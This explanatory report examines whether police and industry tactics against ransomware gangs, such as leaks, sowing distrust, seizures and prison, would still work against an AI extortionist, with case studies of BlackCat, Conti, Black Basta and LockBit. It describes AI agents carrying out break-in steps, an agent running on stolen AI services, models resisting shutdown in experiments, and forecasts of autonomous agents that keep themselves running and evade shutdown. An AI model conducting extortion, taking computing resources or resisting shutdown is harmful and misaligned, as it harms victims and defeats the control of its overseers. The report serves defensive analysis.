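# Whether Counter-Ransomware Tactics Rely on Human Weaknesses an AI Extortionist Would Lack

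## How does ransomware work, and when does a defence rely on human weakness?

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that nobody can open them without a key the attacker holds. The attacker offers the key for a ransom, normally in cryptocurrency. Many groups now copy the files first and also threaten to publish them, and some skip the encryption and rely on that threat alone. Police, security companies and researchers have often hurt these groups by exploiting their members' greed, vanity, wish to travel and distrust of one another. They have also seized servers, accounts and money. AI systems have begun to carry out parts of such attacks, which raises the question of how many of these tactics would still work if the extortionist were an AI system acting for itself.

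### One attack from break-in to cash-out

Few ransomware gangs carry out attacks entirely on their own. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, describes ransomware-as-a-service as the most common business model. In this model, a core group supplies the malware and a payment site, and partners called affiliates carry out the attacks for a share of the ransom.

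ALPHV, also known as BlackCat, worked this way from late 2021 and attacked more than 1,000 organisations. Prosecutors described one of its attacks in *United States of America vs. Ryan Clifford Goldberg and Kevin Tyler Martin* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida. On 13 May 2023, Goldberg, Martin and a third man, Angelo Martino, attacked a medical device company in Tampa. All three worked in cybersecurity and have since pleaded guilty.

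Before an attack, BlackCat's developers recruited and vetted affiliates, then gave each one a password-protected control panel on the dark web, the part of the internet reached through anonymising software. This required servers, accounts and some mutual trust, since neither side could take the other to court.

Affiliates can buy much of what they need for the next step, the break-in. The NCSC and NCA found stolen passwords for most services on sale for under $100. Initial access brokers buy such passwords in bulk, test them, work out how large each company is and resell the promising ones for thousands of dollars. Affiliates therefore choose most victims because access to them is available. Once inside, the affiliate explores the network, copies valuable data out, deletes any backups he can reach and runs the encryption program. For this he needs his own skill, tools and machines, usually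 including a command-and-control server, which he uses to send instructions to infected machines.

BlackCat's ransom note directed victims to the panel, where they could bargain with the attackers. A group can add pressure with a leak site, where it names victims and threatens to publish their data. Victims often hire a professional negotiator. BlackCat attackers paid one, Martino, for the confidential negotiating positions of five of his employer's clients, which let them push up the ransoms, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims*.

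The three men demanded about $10 million from the Tampa company and received about $1.27 million. They attacked four other businesses that year, with known demands of $300,000 to $5 million, but only the Tampa company paid. That fits the view of the NCSC and NCA that few victims end up paying. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* describes a 2026 survey by the security firm Semperis in which 59% of respondents had paid at least once. This seems to conflict with the agencies' view, but 69% of the victims surveyed had suffered several successful attacks within a year, so the 59% is not a rate per attack.

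The administrators took 20%, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Americans Plead Guilty to Targeting Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat*, and the three men split the rest equally. On the Tampa ransom, that was roughly $255,000 for BlackCat and $340,000 for each of the men. To spend the money, criminals have to turn it into ordinary currency. They break the payment into small transfers, pass it through many addresses and find an exchange that does little to check where money comes from, such as SUEX, which the U.S. Treasury has sanctioned.

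Larger groups need far more people. Europol's *Ransomware groups business structure* puts senior managers and back-end developers at the core, followed by system administrators, negotiators, recruiters, lawyers and a human resources department. The sellers of hosting, network access and money laundering are outside these layers. These people all have to be paid, and when the head of the group behind the Conti ransomware left in early 2022 with most of the wage money, the rest had to disband for a time.

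### Four kinds of lever, and a test

This report uses "lever" to mean any measure that reduces attacks or ransom payments, or raises the attacker's costs. It sorts levers into four kinds by what makes them work.

A trait-based defence works because the attacker has a human disposition such as greed, vanity, fear of prison or the wish to travel. The threat of prison is the plainest example. Goldberg tried to flee abroad, and the FBI tracked him through ten countries, according to Help Net Security's *Two cybersecurity pros get prison time for helping ransomware gang* (2026). He and Martin were each sentenced to four years, which deters other people to the extent that they fear the same punishment.

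Defences that target cooperation work because a ransomware attack succeeds only if several parties trust one another, whoever they are. Operation Cronos, the 2024 police action against the LockBit group, was partly an attempt to turn the group's affiliates against its leader.

A resource-based lever works because the operation needs servers, computing power, accounts or money that others can cut off. The FBI used one in December 2023 when it seized several of BlackCat's websites. In the same operation it gave hundreds of victims a tool that unlocked their files, which by the Justice Department's count saved them about $99 million in ransoms. The tool was a victim-side lever, one that changes what victims believe or can do. Insurers have another. *Cyber Insurance and the Ransomware Challenge*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that insurers could reward response firms that advise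 clients to pay only as a last resort.

A lever relies on a human trait if it would stop working once that trait was removed and everything else stayed the same. The FBI's unlocking tool would still work, because a victim who can restore her files has less reason to pay, whether the extortionist is a person or an AI. Prison would no longer deter an offender who felt no fear, but it would still take him out of action. Software can't be imprisoned, and the nearest equivalent is to seize the machines it runs on. Arrest is therefore a trait-based lever where it frightens people and closer to a resource-based one where it takes them out of action.

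A single tactic can be both resource-based and cooperation-based. DarkSide was the ransomware that the FBI linked to the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier. Law enforcement seized the cryptocurrency of the affiliate responsible, and the DarkSide brand then collapsed. The seizure may not fully explain the collapse, because the pipeline attack had drawn unusual attention to the group. The seizure was resource-based because it took money, and cooperation-based because affiliates tend to leave a service that attracts the police, and a service without affiliates earns nothing. Both effects require only that the attackers need money for something, not that they are greedy. An AI extortionist with no affiliates would still lose the cryptocurrency, but it would have no brand to damage.

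### Three kinds of attacker

The importance of the test depends on who or what is attacking. An AI-assisted gang consists of human criminals who use AI for parts of an attack. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (2026) describes one such gang, the group behind the Aur0ra ransomware. Researchers at the security firm Sophos recovered records showing that the group gave AI agents stolen logins, targets and objectives. The agents mapped networks, searched for passwords and in some cases gained control of a victim's central account system. People still broke in and launched the ransomware. Every tactic that works against a human gang should also work against this one, because its members can still quarrel, boast and take holidays.

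A human-directed agent is an AI system that carries out most of an attack for the person who set it up and chose the target. JADEPUFFER is the best-known possible case. Cawley (2026) reported in *Experts warn of the first documented case of 'agentic ransomware'* that a language model ran the attack and that the encrypted data was lost.

The line between these two kinds is blurred. ITPro's *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* describes an attack on British schools by the 3AM group. The security firm Bitdefender concluded that a person chose the objectives while an AI agent carried out the steps and retried those that failed. At one point the attacker dropped a failing command and rewrote it for a different tool within 47 seconds, faster than Bitdefender thought anyone could write it by hand. Tactics that exploit human traits can still affect the person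 behind such a system, but that person may be working alone, with no partners to fall out with.

An autonomous AI extortionist would extort for its own ends, with no human operator. Nobody has documented one, though people often call attacks autonomous when a human directs them. Chris Inglis, a former US National Cyber Director who sits on the Semperis board, told CBS News that autonomous ransomware attacks are already happening, but his example was a person instructing an AI system to hold a company's data hostage. In this report, such a system counts as a human-directed agent.

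### How soon could an AI run the whole operation?

A March 2026 report defines a fully autonomous attacker, which it calls a "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" (HACCA), as an AI system that can start and sustain a whole offensive cyber operation without human supervision. It sets the minimum level using a scale of attackers' resources from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. At that level, ten experienced hackers spend several months and up to $1 million on an operation. Conti and REvil are at that level. A HACCA would have to break into well-defended networks over weeks or longer. It would also have to keep itself running by setting up its own machines, coordinating its copies, finding computing power and money, avoiding shutdown and improving over time.

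Most HACCAs in this account would work for a state or a gang, and many would spy or sabotage rather than extort anyone. A HACCA would become a threat actor in its own right if its operators lost control of it, which could happen because it pursued goals they did not intend, an adversary tampered with it, or many agents interacted in ways nobody foresaw. The researchers consider such a loss of control unlikely with early HACCAs.

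Their rough date for technical feasibility is 2028 to 2030. It rests on time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. If horizons keep doubling at a steady pace, the wait for any target is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(target ÷ current horizon). The researchers took one working month, about 192 hours, as the target and ran the sum twice:

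- For software tasks they started from 6 hours 34 minutes, the figure that the evaluation organisation METR had for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. At seven months per doubling, 4.9 doublings lead to late 2028.
- For hacking tasks they started from 1 hour 20 minutes in mid-2025, a figure from the UK AI Security Institute. At eight months per doubling, 7.2 doublings lead to the second quarter of 2030.

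The researchers call this a naive extrapolation, and its assumptions are easy to challenge. A month may be too short a target, and a six-month target would push the window to 2030–2032. A 50% success rate may be too low for steps that allow only one try, and at 80% GPT-5.2's horizon falls to 55 minutes. Neither set of tasks covers staying hidden for months or coordinating many agents against an opponent who adapts. However, an attacker who can retry easily may not need high reliability at most steps.

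Results published since then point to an earlier date, at least for the software half. At the assumed pace, the best horizon should have reached about nine hours by March 2026. METR's May 2026 update of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March, at 16 hours or more. The UK AI Security Institute's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter 80% horizon. Starting from 16 hours, the same calculation reaches a working month in spring 2028 at the old pace and in mid-2027 at the faster one. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its present tasks, so nobody can follow the trend much further using them. The institute's results on hacking tasks are also ahead of the earlier trend, which makes 2030 look late but doesn't establish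 a new date. None of these results measures self-maintenance skills, which could well be the last to arrive.

### What an AI extortionist might escape, and what might catch it

One position is that an AI escapes the most effective levers. The authorities seized $10 million of assets from Martino, including a food truck and a luxury fishing boat. An AI system has no use for a boat, cannot go to prison and might need no partners who could inform on it. How much this matters depends on how much of the damage to past gangs came from trait-based and cooperation-based levers rather than from seizures and from victims who could recover without paying. It also depends on whether a given AI system lacks the trait. In some experiments models have resisted shutdown, and a system that does so may respond to a threat of shutdown much as a person responds to the threat of prison.

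Others stress that an AI system can act only while a capable machine is running it, whereas a human extortionist can lie low for a year. The HACCA researchers guess that the first such system would need tens to hundreds of high-end AI chips. It could use a commercial model instead, but then the provider could cut it off. Theft can also meet the need for computing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes an agent built to run on other people's AI services at their expense, with a budget of up to 100,000 actions and no human approval. The need also shrinks with time, since a single gaming graphics card can run models that match the best of six to twelve months earlier.

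An AI attacker may also have weaknesses that no person has. In the attack on British schools, the agent tried to reach the backup software on the wrong port and with the wrong login method, the kind of mistake a model makes when it works from memory. A language model may also treat text it reads as an instruction, so it might obey a note in the victim's files telling it to stop and hand over its tools, which a human attacker would ignore. The Symantec team captured their agent's full set of instructions because it had sent its work to a honeypot, a decoy system that posed as an unprotected AI service. The decoy never ran the agent's tools, so the capture is good evidence of how the agent was meant to work, but not of how well it would have done against a real victim.

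## Why have ransomware groups been betrayed by their own members?

An extortionist that works alone has no partners who could inform on it, cheat it or publish its messages. How much that would help depends on why human gangs have had these problems. Someone leaked the private chats of Conti in 2022 and of Black Basta in 2025. BlackCat robbed one of its own affiliates in 2024. A hacker published the database behind LockBit's control panel in 2025, though that was probably not a betrayal. Personal motives such as anger explain some of this, and the rest comes from bad security and the difficulty of sharing money among strangers who cannot sue one another.

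### Conti and the war in Ukraine

On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, Conti's leaders posted an aggressive pro-Russian message on their website. Two days later an anonymous Twitter account published the group's internal chats. The Record's *Conti ransomware gang chats leaked by pro-Ukraine member* attributed the leak to a member, probably Ukrainian, who had broken into the gang's chat server. In ITPro's *Conti ransomware gang data leaked by Ukrainian cyber researcher*, Alex Holden of the firm Hold Security said instead that the leaker was a Ukrainian researcher with access to the gang's systems. If Holden is right, an outsider had infiltrated Conti and no member betrayed it. In both accounts the motive was anger about the war.

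SecurityWeek counted nearly 400 files in the Conti leak, with messages from January 2021 up to the day of the leak. They included members' Bitcoin addresses, details of the group's hiring methods and its negotiations with victims. Researchers have since used the files to trace ransom payments, study money laundering and map the group's hierarchy, which was much like an ordinary company's, according to *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network* (2026).

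The leak's immediate effect on Conti was brief. The group began taking its exposed servers offline on 2 March and had resumed normal operations by 9 March, according to Rapid7's *Conti Ransomware Group Internal Chats Leaked Over Russia-Ukraine Conflict* (2022). It dropped the Conti name later that year, but the leak was not its only problem. A message that February told staff that the boss had apparently decided to lie low and that the reserve funds did not cover the last salaries. Several members joined Black Basta, which launched in 2022 and soon became one of the most damaging groups.

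Another Conti affiliate leaked material because he was unhappy with his earnings, according to The Record's *Black Basta is latest ransomware group to be hit by leak*. A group can avoid political quarrels by keeping its views to itself, as LockBit did when it stayed neutral in the war, but complaints about pay are harder to avoid.

### BlackCat and the $22 million ransom

BlackCat's core group cheated an affiliate, and the quarrel was entirely about money. In February 2024 an attack on Change Healthcare, an American health care company, disrupted the supply of prescription drugs across the country. On 1 March a cryptocurrency address linked to BlackCat received about $22 million. Two days later, according to Krebs on Security (2024), an affiliate with the username "Notchy" complained on Ramp, a Russian-language criminal forum, that BlackCat had kept the whole ransom and suspended his account.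 He also said he still had the four terabytes of stolen data, so the company had apparently paid for a deletion that never happened.

BlackCat did not pay him. Its representative announced that the group was closing, blamed "the feds" and said it had found a buyer for its source code. An FBI seizure notice appeared on its site, but several researchers noticed that the image looked like a copy of the one the FBI had posted there in December 2023. Fabian Wosar of the security firm Emsisoft called the closure an exit scam, in which the people running a service keep their partners' money and disappear.

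Some arithmetic helps explain the timing of BlackCat's theft. Suppose the core group keeps a fraction *c* of each ransom *R*. If it steals the affiliate's share, it immediately gains an extra (1 − *c*)*R* but loses its cut of all future ransoms. Theft is therefore more profitable when the group expects its future cuts to total less than (1 − *c*)*R*.

BlackCat's affiliates earned between 60% and 90% of each ransom. After the FBI's action in December, the group raised its top rate to 90%, which SecurityWeek described as an incentive to get the operation back on track. At that rate, BlackCat would have kept $2.2 million of the Change Healthcare payment if it had paid the affiliate. Stealing the affiliate's share brought in another $19.8 million, as much as BlackCat's cut of nine more ransoms of the same size. At the 60% rate, the theft would have been worth only one and a half more ransoms.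 The higher commission made affiliates more willing to work for BlackCat, but it also increased what the group could gain by robbing them. After the police action, the group also had good reason to expect few future ransoms.

Notchy could not go to court. Ramp's administrator, who rules on disputes between criminals, accepted that BlackCat was running an exit scam, according to SOCRadar's *ALPHV’s Roller Coaster, $22 Million Ransom*. Such a ruling damages a group's reputation, which is a weak penalty for a group that is closing anyway. CyberScoop's *ALPHV steps up laundering of Change Healthcare ransom payments* describes how BlackCat spent the following weeks laundering its money while Notchy went quiet.

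Affiliates also cheat the core group. *Ransomware Affiliate Double-Crosses Operator to Steal Victim Funds* (Muncaster, 2026) describes an affiliate of a group called The Gentlemen who set up his own leak site and used it to extort more than two dozen victims without passing on the group's cut. Gangs can't take cheats to court, and some consider violence instead. In leaked chats, members of the Silent Ransom Group, which steals data from law firms, discussed a "punishment" team for people accused of cheating. Martin (2026) found no evidence that they acted on the idea, according to *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms*.

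### Black Basta was failing before its chats leaked

On 11 February 2025, someone using the name ExploitWhispers published about 197,000 Black Basta messages from 80 chatrooms, according to *Black Basta exposed* (Dissent, 2025). The messages covered the year to September 2024. ExploitWhispers claimed to be punishing the group for attacking Russian banks, a plausible motive because the Russian state tolerates these gangs only while they leave domestic targets alone. However, *Internal Chat Logs of Ransomware Group Leaked* (Communications of the ACM) reports that analysts at the security firm Intel 471 could not find the attacks on banks. The logs did contain 533 Russian internet addresses, compared with 1,866 American ones.

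ExploitWhispers also accused the group's alleged leader, Oleg Nefedov, of putting his own profits ahead of its unity. That sounds like a colleague's grudge, and Keegan Keplinger of the security firm SpyCloud thought the vengeful tone suggested the leaker was already in the chatrooms. Nobody has confirmed this, and The Record left open the possibility that the leaker was an independent researcher or part of a covert police operation.

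Black Basta was already declining before the leak. It had last named a victim on 11 January, a month before the leak. The security firm PRODAFT found that the group had been mostly inactive since the start of the year because of internal conflicts, and some of its operators had taken ransoms without supplying working decryption tools. Security Affairs' *Leaked Black Basta chat logs reveal internal conflicts* also reported that key members had left for other groups.

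The leak may have made a comeback harder, but it seems to have slowed the group's members less than Jambul Tologonov of the security firm Trellix expected. He argued that they would struggle to reuse their tools, hosting companies or cryptocurrency wallets without being linked to past attacks, because researchers could now recognise all three. Some moved to a group called Cactus and kept using the same remote-access tool, which helped researchers spot them but didn't stop them working.

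In January 2026 police in Ukraine and Germany announced that they had identified two more suspects, and Nefedov was added to the EU's most-wanted list (The Hacker News, 2026). It is unclear how much the chats contributed, because Western agencies had already sanctioned more than a dozen people from the network behind Conti and were probably still watching them. Nefedov may have returned to ransomware. Dissent (2026), in *Former Conti member, now known as “Devman,” added to Interpol’s wanted list*, identifies him as Devman, a newer ransomware operator.

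### The LockBit leak came from outside

Affiliates who tried to log in to LockBit's panel on 7 May 2025 found a message telling them that crime is bad, signed "xoxo from Prague", with a link to a copy of the panel's database. According to Cisco Talos' *xoxo to Prague*, the database contained 4,423 negotiation messages involving 208 victims, and 75 user accounts with unencrypted passwords. heise online's *Ransomware* suggested that the intruder may have used a flaw in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Paganini (2025) reported in *The LockBit ransomware site was breached, database dump was leaked online* that LockBit's administrator admitted the breach but said no private keys had leaked. Nobody has identified the hacker, and there is no public evidence that a member was involved.

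A year later, something similar happened to The Gentlemen. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026) describes a leak that exposed nine accounts, including that of the administrator who builds the ransomware and pays the affiliates. According to IT Voice, the likely cause was a breach at 4VPS, a hosting company the group used.

### What LockBit's database showed

LockBit's leaked database, which covers December 2024 to April 2025, shows that the group was working mostly with people it barely knew. Its administrators had labelled 62 of the 75 users "newbie", five "verified", four "pentester" and one "scammer" (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, *Inside LockBit*, 2025). At least seven usernames resembled those of affiliates from before the 2024 police takeover. Newcomers could join a low-tier programme for $777, though only 12 of the 2,338 Bitcoin addresses set aside for that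 fee received a payment. Some newcomers may have paid in Monero, a cryptocurrency that is harder to trace.

The researchers analysed only the attackers' messages from 51 of the negotiation chats. They used a language model to turn each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then grouped similar messages with a clustering algorithm. This gave 24 groups, which they labelled with the help of GPT-4 mini and checked by hand. Finally, they counted how often one kind of message followed another across 148 stretches of conversation.

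The most common topics were demands, price bargaining, free test decryptions, threats to publish data and instructions for using the decryption tool. The researchers concluded that LockBit had a de facto playbook that it could hand to affiliates. The evidence is fairly weak. Their measure of how cleanly the groups separate was 0.124, on a scale where 1 means fully distinct and 0 means overlapping. Extortionists might also follow similar steps without sharing a script.

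Individual chats show that attackers read victims' insurance contracts and bank statements to decide how much to demand, and that some offered a discount of about 20% for payment in Monero. Some victims, including several who had paid, complained that they could not decrypt their files. One victim of RansomHub, a rival group, ended up bargaining with LockBit because the affiliate had switched groups and taken the stolen data with him.

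The researchers searched all public Bitcoin transactions up to 31 May 2025. The chats contained 25 payment addresses, of which 19 had received a total of 6.77 bitcoin, about $700,000 at the price the paper uses elsewhere. In 16 of the 19 cases, between 19% and 20% of the money went to a LockBit address, which matches the share LockBit advertises, and the rest presumably went to the affiliate. The LockBit shares that the researchers traced totaled only about $70,000. Three more LockBit addresses received about $450,000 from senders the researchers could not match to any chat. Krebs on Security cites an estimate that LockBit had extorted more than $120 million before the 2024 takeover.

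The payment ledger does not show who controlled each address before the ransom was split, but that person could have kept everything. LockBit's cut usually moved almost at once, while the remainder sometimes stayed for up to a week. Even so, the agreed division held in nearly every case the researchers could trace. Sharing ransoms without courts to enforce the split is risky, but it can work as long as both sides expect more ransoms to come.

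LockBit listed no new victims after May 2025, according to Red Hot Cyber, and seemed to have abandoned its servers. Some of that decline came earlier. Arete, an incident response firm, found LockBit quiet for most of 2025 and never saw an attack with version 4.0 of its software, which affiliates had received in February. In September the administrator asked to rejoin XSS, a leading criminal forum that had banned him, but its members voted against him. That month LockBit released version 5.0 and asked new affiliates for a deposit of about $500. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025* soon identified more than 15 victims. Red Hot Cyber interprets the low price as an attempt to regain influence after the police action and the leak, although the database shows that LockBit had already been selling entry for $777.

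### Which of these causes need a human attacker?

Some leaks have depended on personal grievances. Conti's leak would not have happened if nobody with access had cared about Ukraine, and whoever leaked the Black Basta chats seems to have resented the group's leader. These weaknesses come from human traits, so an AI system working alone would probably not have them. An AI that relied on human helpers would still be exposed to theirs.

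Cheating over money, by contrast, can make sense for any party that wants money, holds it before its partner does and expects the partnership to end soon, as it did for BlackCat. Greed makes people more likely to cheat, but an AI that needed money for computing power could reach the same conclusion, as could an affiliate dealing with an AI. This weakness is cooperation-based, and it disappears only if the attacker has no partners to pay. Whether copies of one AI would cheat each other is a separate question.

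Outside hackers need only a mistake by the ransomware group. LockBit stored its passwords unencrypted, and The Gentlemen apparently depended on a hosting company that someone else could break into. An AI might write more secure software than LockBit did, but it would still have to run that software somewhere, and it couldn't control the security of a company whose servers it rented.

### How much did the leaks hurt?

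These betrayals hurt individual groups less than the headlines suggested. Conti was working normally within about ten days, and Black Basta and LockBit were both already in decline. The Gentlemen are the clearest case of a group that withstood a leak. They were growing fast when their database leaked in May 2026, and by July they had overtaken Qilin as the most prolific group. BlackCat's exit scam did end a brand, but its operators chose to end it and left with the money.

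Ransomware has not declined overall despite the leaks. Groups named 2,122 victims in the first quarter of 2026, the second-highest first quarter on record, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026), and activity reached record levels in the third quarter. Attacks might have risen faster without the leaks, but there is no good way to measure that. Still, most of the people involved kept their skills and contacts, and other groups were ready to take them in.

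## Did police efforts to destroy trust in LockBit work?

In 2024 police tried to create the kind of distrust that had troubled Conti and BlackCat. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) led Operation Cronos, an international action that took over LockBit's servers. The police then used the group's website to persuade its partners, rivals and victims not to trust it. LockBit lost most of its income and was still much smaller in 2025. Distrust probably explains part of the fall, but the police seized servers, arrested people and froze money at the same time, and the available studies can't fully separate these effects.

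### The takeover, the countdowns and the name

LockBit was the largest ransomware group at the time, accounting for a quarter of all victims named on leak sites in 2023, according to figures from the security firm Secureworks in Computer Weekly's *A landscape forever altered?* (2025). The NCA had already infiltrated LockBit's network when the group's sites stopped responding on the evening of 19 February 2024. About an hour later the sites returned with a police banner telling visitors to come back at 11:30 the next morning, according to Paganini's *More details about Operation Cronos that disrupted Lockbit operation* (2024).

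The next day the leak site looked much the same, but the clocks that had shown victims how long they had before LockBit published their data now counted down to police announcements. The police also published research by the security firm Trend Micro on the seized site. The firm's *Unveiling the Fallout* reports that the site carried news of arrests and charges, screenshots of the affiliates' control panel, a list of their usernames and an offer of decryption keys.

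According to the National Crime Agency's *International investigation disrupts the world's most harmful cyber crime group*, police controlled the system affiliates used to build and carry out attacks and had its source code. They had also seized the servers behind LockBit's tool for copying victims' data and taken down 28 of the affiliates' servers. Police in Poland and Ukraine had arrested two people, and the authorities had frozen more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts.

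The last countdown of the week promised information about LockBitSupp, the username of LockBit's administrator. He was proud of his anonymity and had recently raised the reward for telling him his own full name from $1 million to $10 million, according to Krebs on Security (2024). He responded to the countdown by doubling the reward. When the countdown ended on 23 February, the police said they knew who he was, where he lived and how much he was worth, but they did not name him. They also said that he "has engaged with Law Enforcement". The NCA declined to answer questions about this, according to CyberScoop's *After LockBit takedown, police try to sow doubt in cybercrime community* (2024).

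LockBit opened a new leak site on 24 February and listed the FBI as its first victim. The entry contained no FBI data, only a long statement in which LockBitSupp admitted neglecting his security and said he would carry on.

On 5 May the police brought the old site back with a new set of countdowns, and on 7 May they identified LockBitSupp as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian national. Britain, the US and Australia imposed sanctions on him. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *United States Sanctions Senior Leader of the LockBit Ransomware Group* (2024) gives his role in developing and distributing the ransomware as the reason. The US also charged him and offered up to $10 million for information leading to his arrest or conviction. He had earlier offered the same amount to anyone who could reveal his name.

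Police announced further action against LockBit on 1 October 2024, including four more arrests. That year investigators also publicised links between Khoroshev and Maksim Yakubets of Evil Corp, a Russian cybercrime group under US sanctions. Yakubets's father-in-law is a former intelligence officer.

### Who the messages were for

The affiliates mattered most, because they carried out the attacks. LockBit could not rob them as easily as BlackCat had robbed Notchy. *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, by Gray, Manatova and colleagues, explains that affiliates collected ransoms in their own wallets, and LockBit withheld the decryption tool until they had paid its share. They still had to trust LockBit to protect its records about them, and the police tried to undermine that trust. Affiliates who logged in found a personal message listing the information the police now had, including their victims,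 their chats and the amounts they had extorted. It said that the police might soon be in touch and added, "You can thank Lockbitsupp and their flawed infrastructure for this situation", according to *Developing LockBit disrupted by law enforcement*.

Some of the messages seem to have been meant for LockBitSupp. Jon DiMaggio of the security firm Analyst1, who has interviewed him, told CyberScoop that the campaign looked "designed for him". Kurtis Minder, a ransomware negotiator, thought the police might be trying to provoke him into saying something careless. The police already claimed to know his name, so they would not have needed such a slip to identify him.

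The campaign made LockBitSupp more suspicious of his partners. Trend Micro found that he searched his affiliates' activity for infiltrators, removed those who had never brought in a ransom and began asking newcomers for a deposit. But he did not give up. For *A Longitudinal Analysis of LockBit 3.0's Extortion Lifecycle*, Pa Pa, Sekine and colleagues (2025) checked LockBit's leak site every six hours for 532 days. They saw a surge of new and relisted victims on 10 May, three days after the police named him.

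The police claim that LockBit's administrator had "engaged" with them was aimed at anyone who might still work with him. Allan Liska of the security firm Recorded Future told CyberScoop that it could mean he was an informant, or that police had infiltrated his inner circle and he had talked to them without knowing it. Either would make him dangerous to deal with. Within an hour, Trend Micro saw Telegram messages repeating a rumour that LockBit was a "snitch". Other criminals thought the lack of detail showed that he had called the police's bluff. The police answered that objection in May by naming him.

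The May release also gave would-be recruits a financial reason to stay away. According to the National Crime Agency's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned*, LockBit had 194 affiliates up to February 2024. Of these, 75 never negotiated with a victim, and another 39 negotiated but apparently never received a ransom. Up to 114 people had paid thousands to join and made themselves targets for the police without earning anything.

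The agency also caught LockBitSupp in a lie. After an attack on a children's hospital in December 2022, he announced that he had thrown out the affiliate responsible, but the affiliate stayed, built 127 more attacks and received several ransoms.

Victims learned that paying LockBit did not get them what it promised. The police found data on its servers from victims who had paid, and later established that the group did not routinely delete stolen data. Some of its decryption tools had also failed. Exposing these failures works on victims, by giving those who want to keep their data private less reason to pay. The police also obtained decryption keys, which could help victims recover their files without paying. They had more than 1,000 keys in February and more than 2,500 by May, well short of the 7,000 or more attacks built with LockBit's services since June 2022.

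### How far did LockBit fall?

The NCA also reported that LockBit had only 69 active affiliates after the takeover, compared with 194 before it. The figures measure different things, because the 194 includes everyone the agency identified up to February 2024, while the 69 includes only those active during the next eleven weeks or so. The 194 also seems to include the administrator, LockBitSupp, since Trend Micro counted 193 accounts without that one, some apparently for testing.

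LockBitSupp's purge also complicates the comparison. If he removed every affiliate who had never earned a ransom, about 80 would have remained, so a count of 69 might not mean many successful affiliates had left. But if some of the 69 were new, more could have left than the count suggests. The agency did find that the affiliates still attacking were less sophisticated and did less damage.

Counts of attacks are better evidence. The NCA reported that average monthly LockBit attacks in the UK had fallen by 73%, though it was judging its own operation. Trend Micro's data also showed a clear drop in infections. In the three weeks after the takeover, the company found only one small cluster of new attacks linked to LockBit's new site, mostly in South Korea. In one victim's chat on the site, the ransom demand was just $2,800.

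Most of what LockBit posted on its leak site after the police takeover was padding that made the gang look more active than it was. Trend Micro examined 95 victims posted in that period and found that more than two-thirds came from attacks before the takeover. Other gangs, mainly BlackCat, had recently claimed some of the rest. LockBit had altered folder dates to make old data look new. It also posted victims in batches, which suggested that one person was running the site rather than many affiliates.

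Intel 471's *Assessing the Disruptions of Ransomware Gangs* (2024) counted 154 claimed victims from the relaunch of LockBit's site to mid-May, down 43% from 268 in the same period of 2023. Intel 471 found that at least 48 of the 154 were duplicates, and excluding them makes the fall about 60%.

Castaño and colleagues cite figures from the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis showing that LockBit's revenue fell by almost 80% after the police action. Gray and colleagues report that the share of compromised victims who paid also fell, from 54% under the old version of LockBit to 11.5% in the panel that leaked in 2025. But this comparison seems to mix affiliates with attacks. The 54% matches the NCA's count of affiliates, in which 80 of the 148 who built attacks apparently received a ransom, while the 11.5% matches 18 payments out of 156 attacks built against companies.

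If the 2025 figure is also counted by affiliate, it is at most 33% (18 of the 54 users who built attacks), which would still be a large fall. However, the leaked data covers only about four months, so some affiliates may not have had time to collect a ransom.

Pa Pa and colleagues examined whether victims behaved differently after police took over LockBit's leak site. They treated a victim's removal from the site before its deadline as a sign of payment. Before the takeover, many removals came more than ten days ahead of the deadline. Afterwards, almost all came in the last five days, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002). The researchers infer that victims found LockBit's threats less credible and waited longer to pay.

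That inference is shaky, because LockBit could remove victims from its leak site for other reasons. Trend Micro also saw entries vanish just before their deadlines in those weeks and thought that some could be fake. If LockBit removes a fake entry before the deadline, it never has to produce stolen data to back it up.

The takeover also left a few victims worse off. When the police struck, LockBit's site listed prices for the data of 83 victims. Pa Pa and colleagues found that 77 of them never reappeared on the site, but six came back without a price, which probably means LockBit gave their data away.

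LockBit survived but shrank. In February 2025 Paul Foster, head of the NCA's cyber crime unit, told Computer Weekly that there had been no known LockBit attacks in Britain for more than four months. In the same article, Greg Linares of the security firm Huntress said the group was still extorting victims, mostly governments and hospitals. LockBit was relying mainly on newcomers when its panel leaked in May 2025, and it found new victims after a relaunch that September.

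Many of LockBit's affiliates joined other ransomware groups. Medusa, a rival group, advertised for new affiliates within days of the takeover and offered them up to 90% of each ransom. RansomHub, which appeared that February, went from four victims in its first month to 16 in April, according to Intel 471. Foster said in 2025 that the overall ransomware threat had levelled off but not decreased. A year after the operation, the consultancy S-RM (2025) found that attacks were still rising and that the benefits of such takedowns were mainly short-term.

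### Was distrust the cause?

Trend Micro argues that the damage to LockBit's brand mattered more than the technical takedown, because affiliates choose a service by its reputation. The timing gives this some support, since LockBit had its site running again within five days but its business did not recover with it.

There is no sign that affiliates rushed to LockBit after BlackCat collapsed in March 2024, even though the collapse left many of them looking for a new service. The BlackCat affiliate Notchy reportedly went to RansomHub. When police disrupted BlackCat in December 2023, by contrast, LockBit gained 20 affiliates in a month, about twice its usual rate. LockBitSupp also padded his victim list, which suggests he thought his reputation needed repair.

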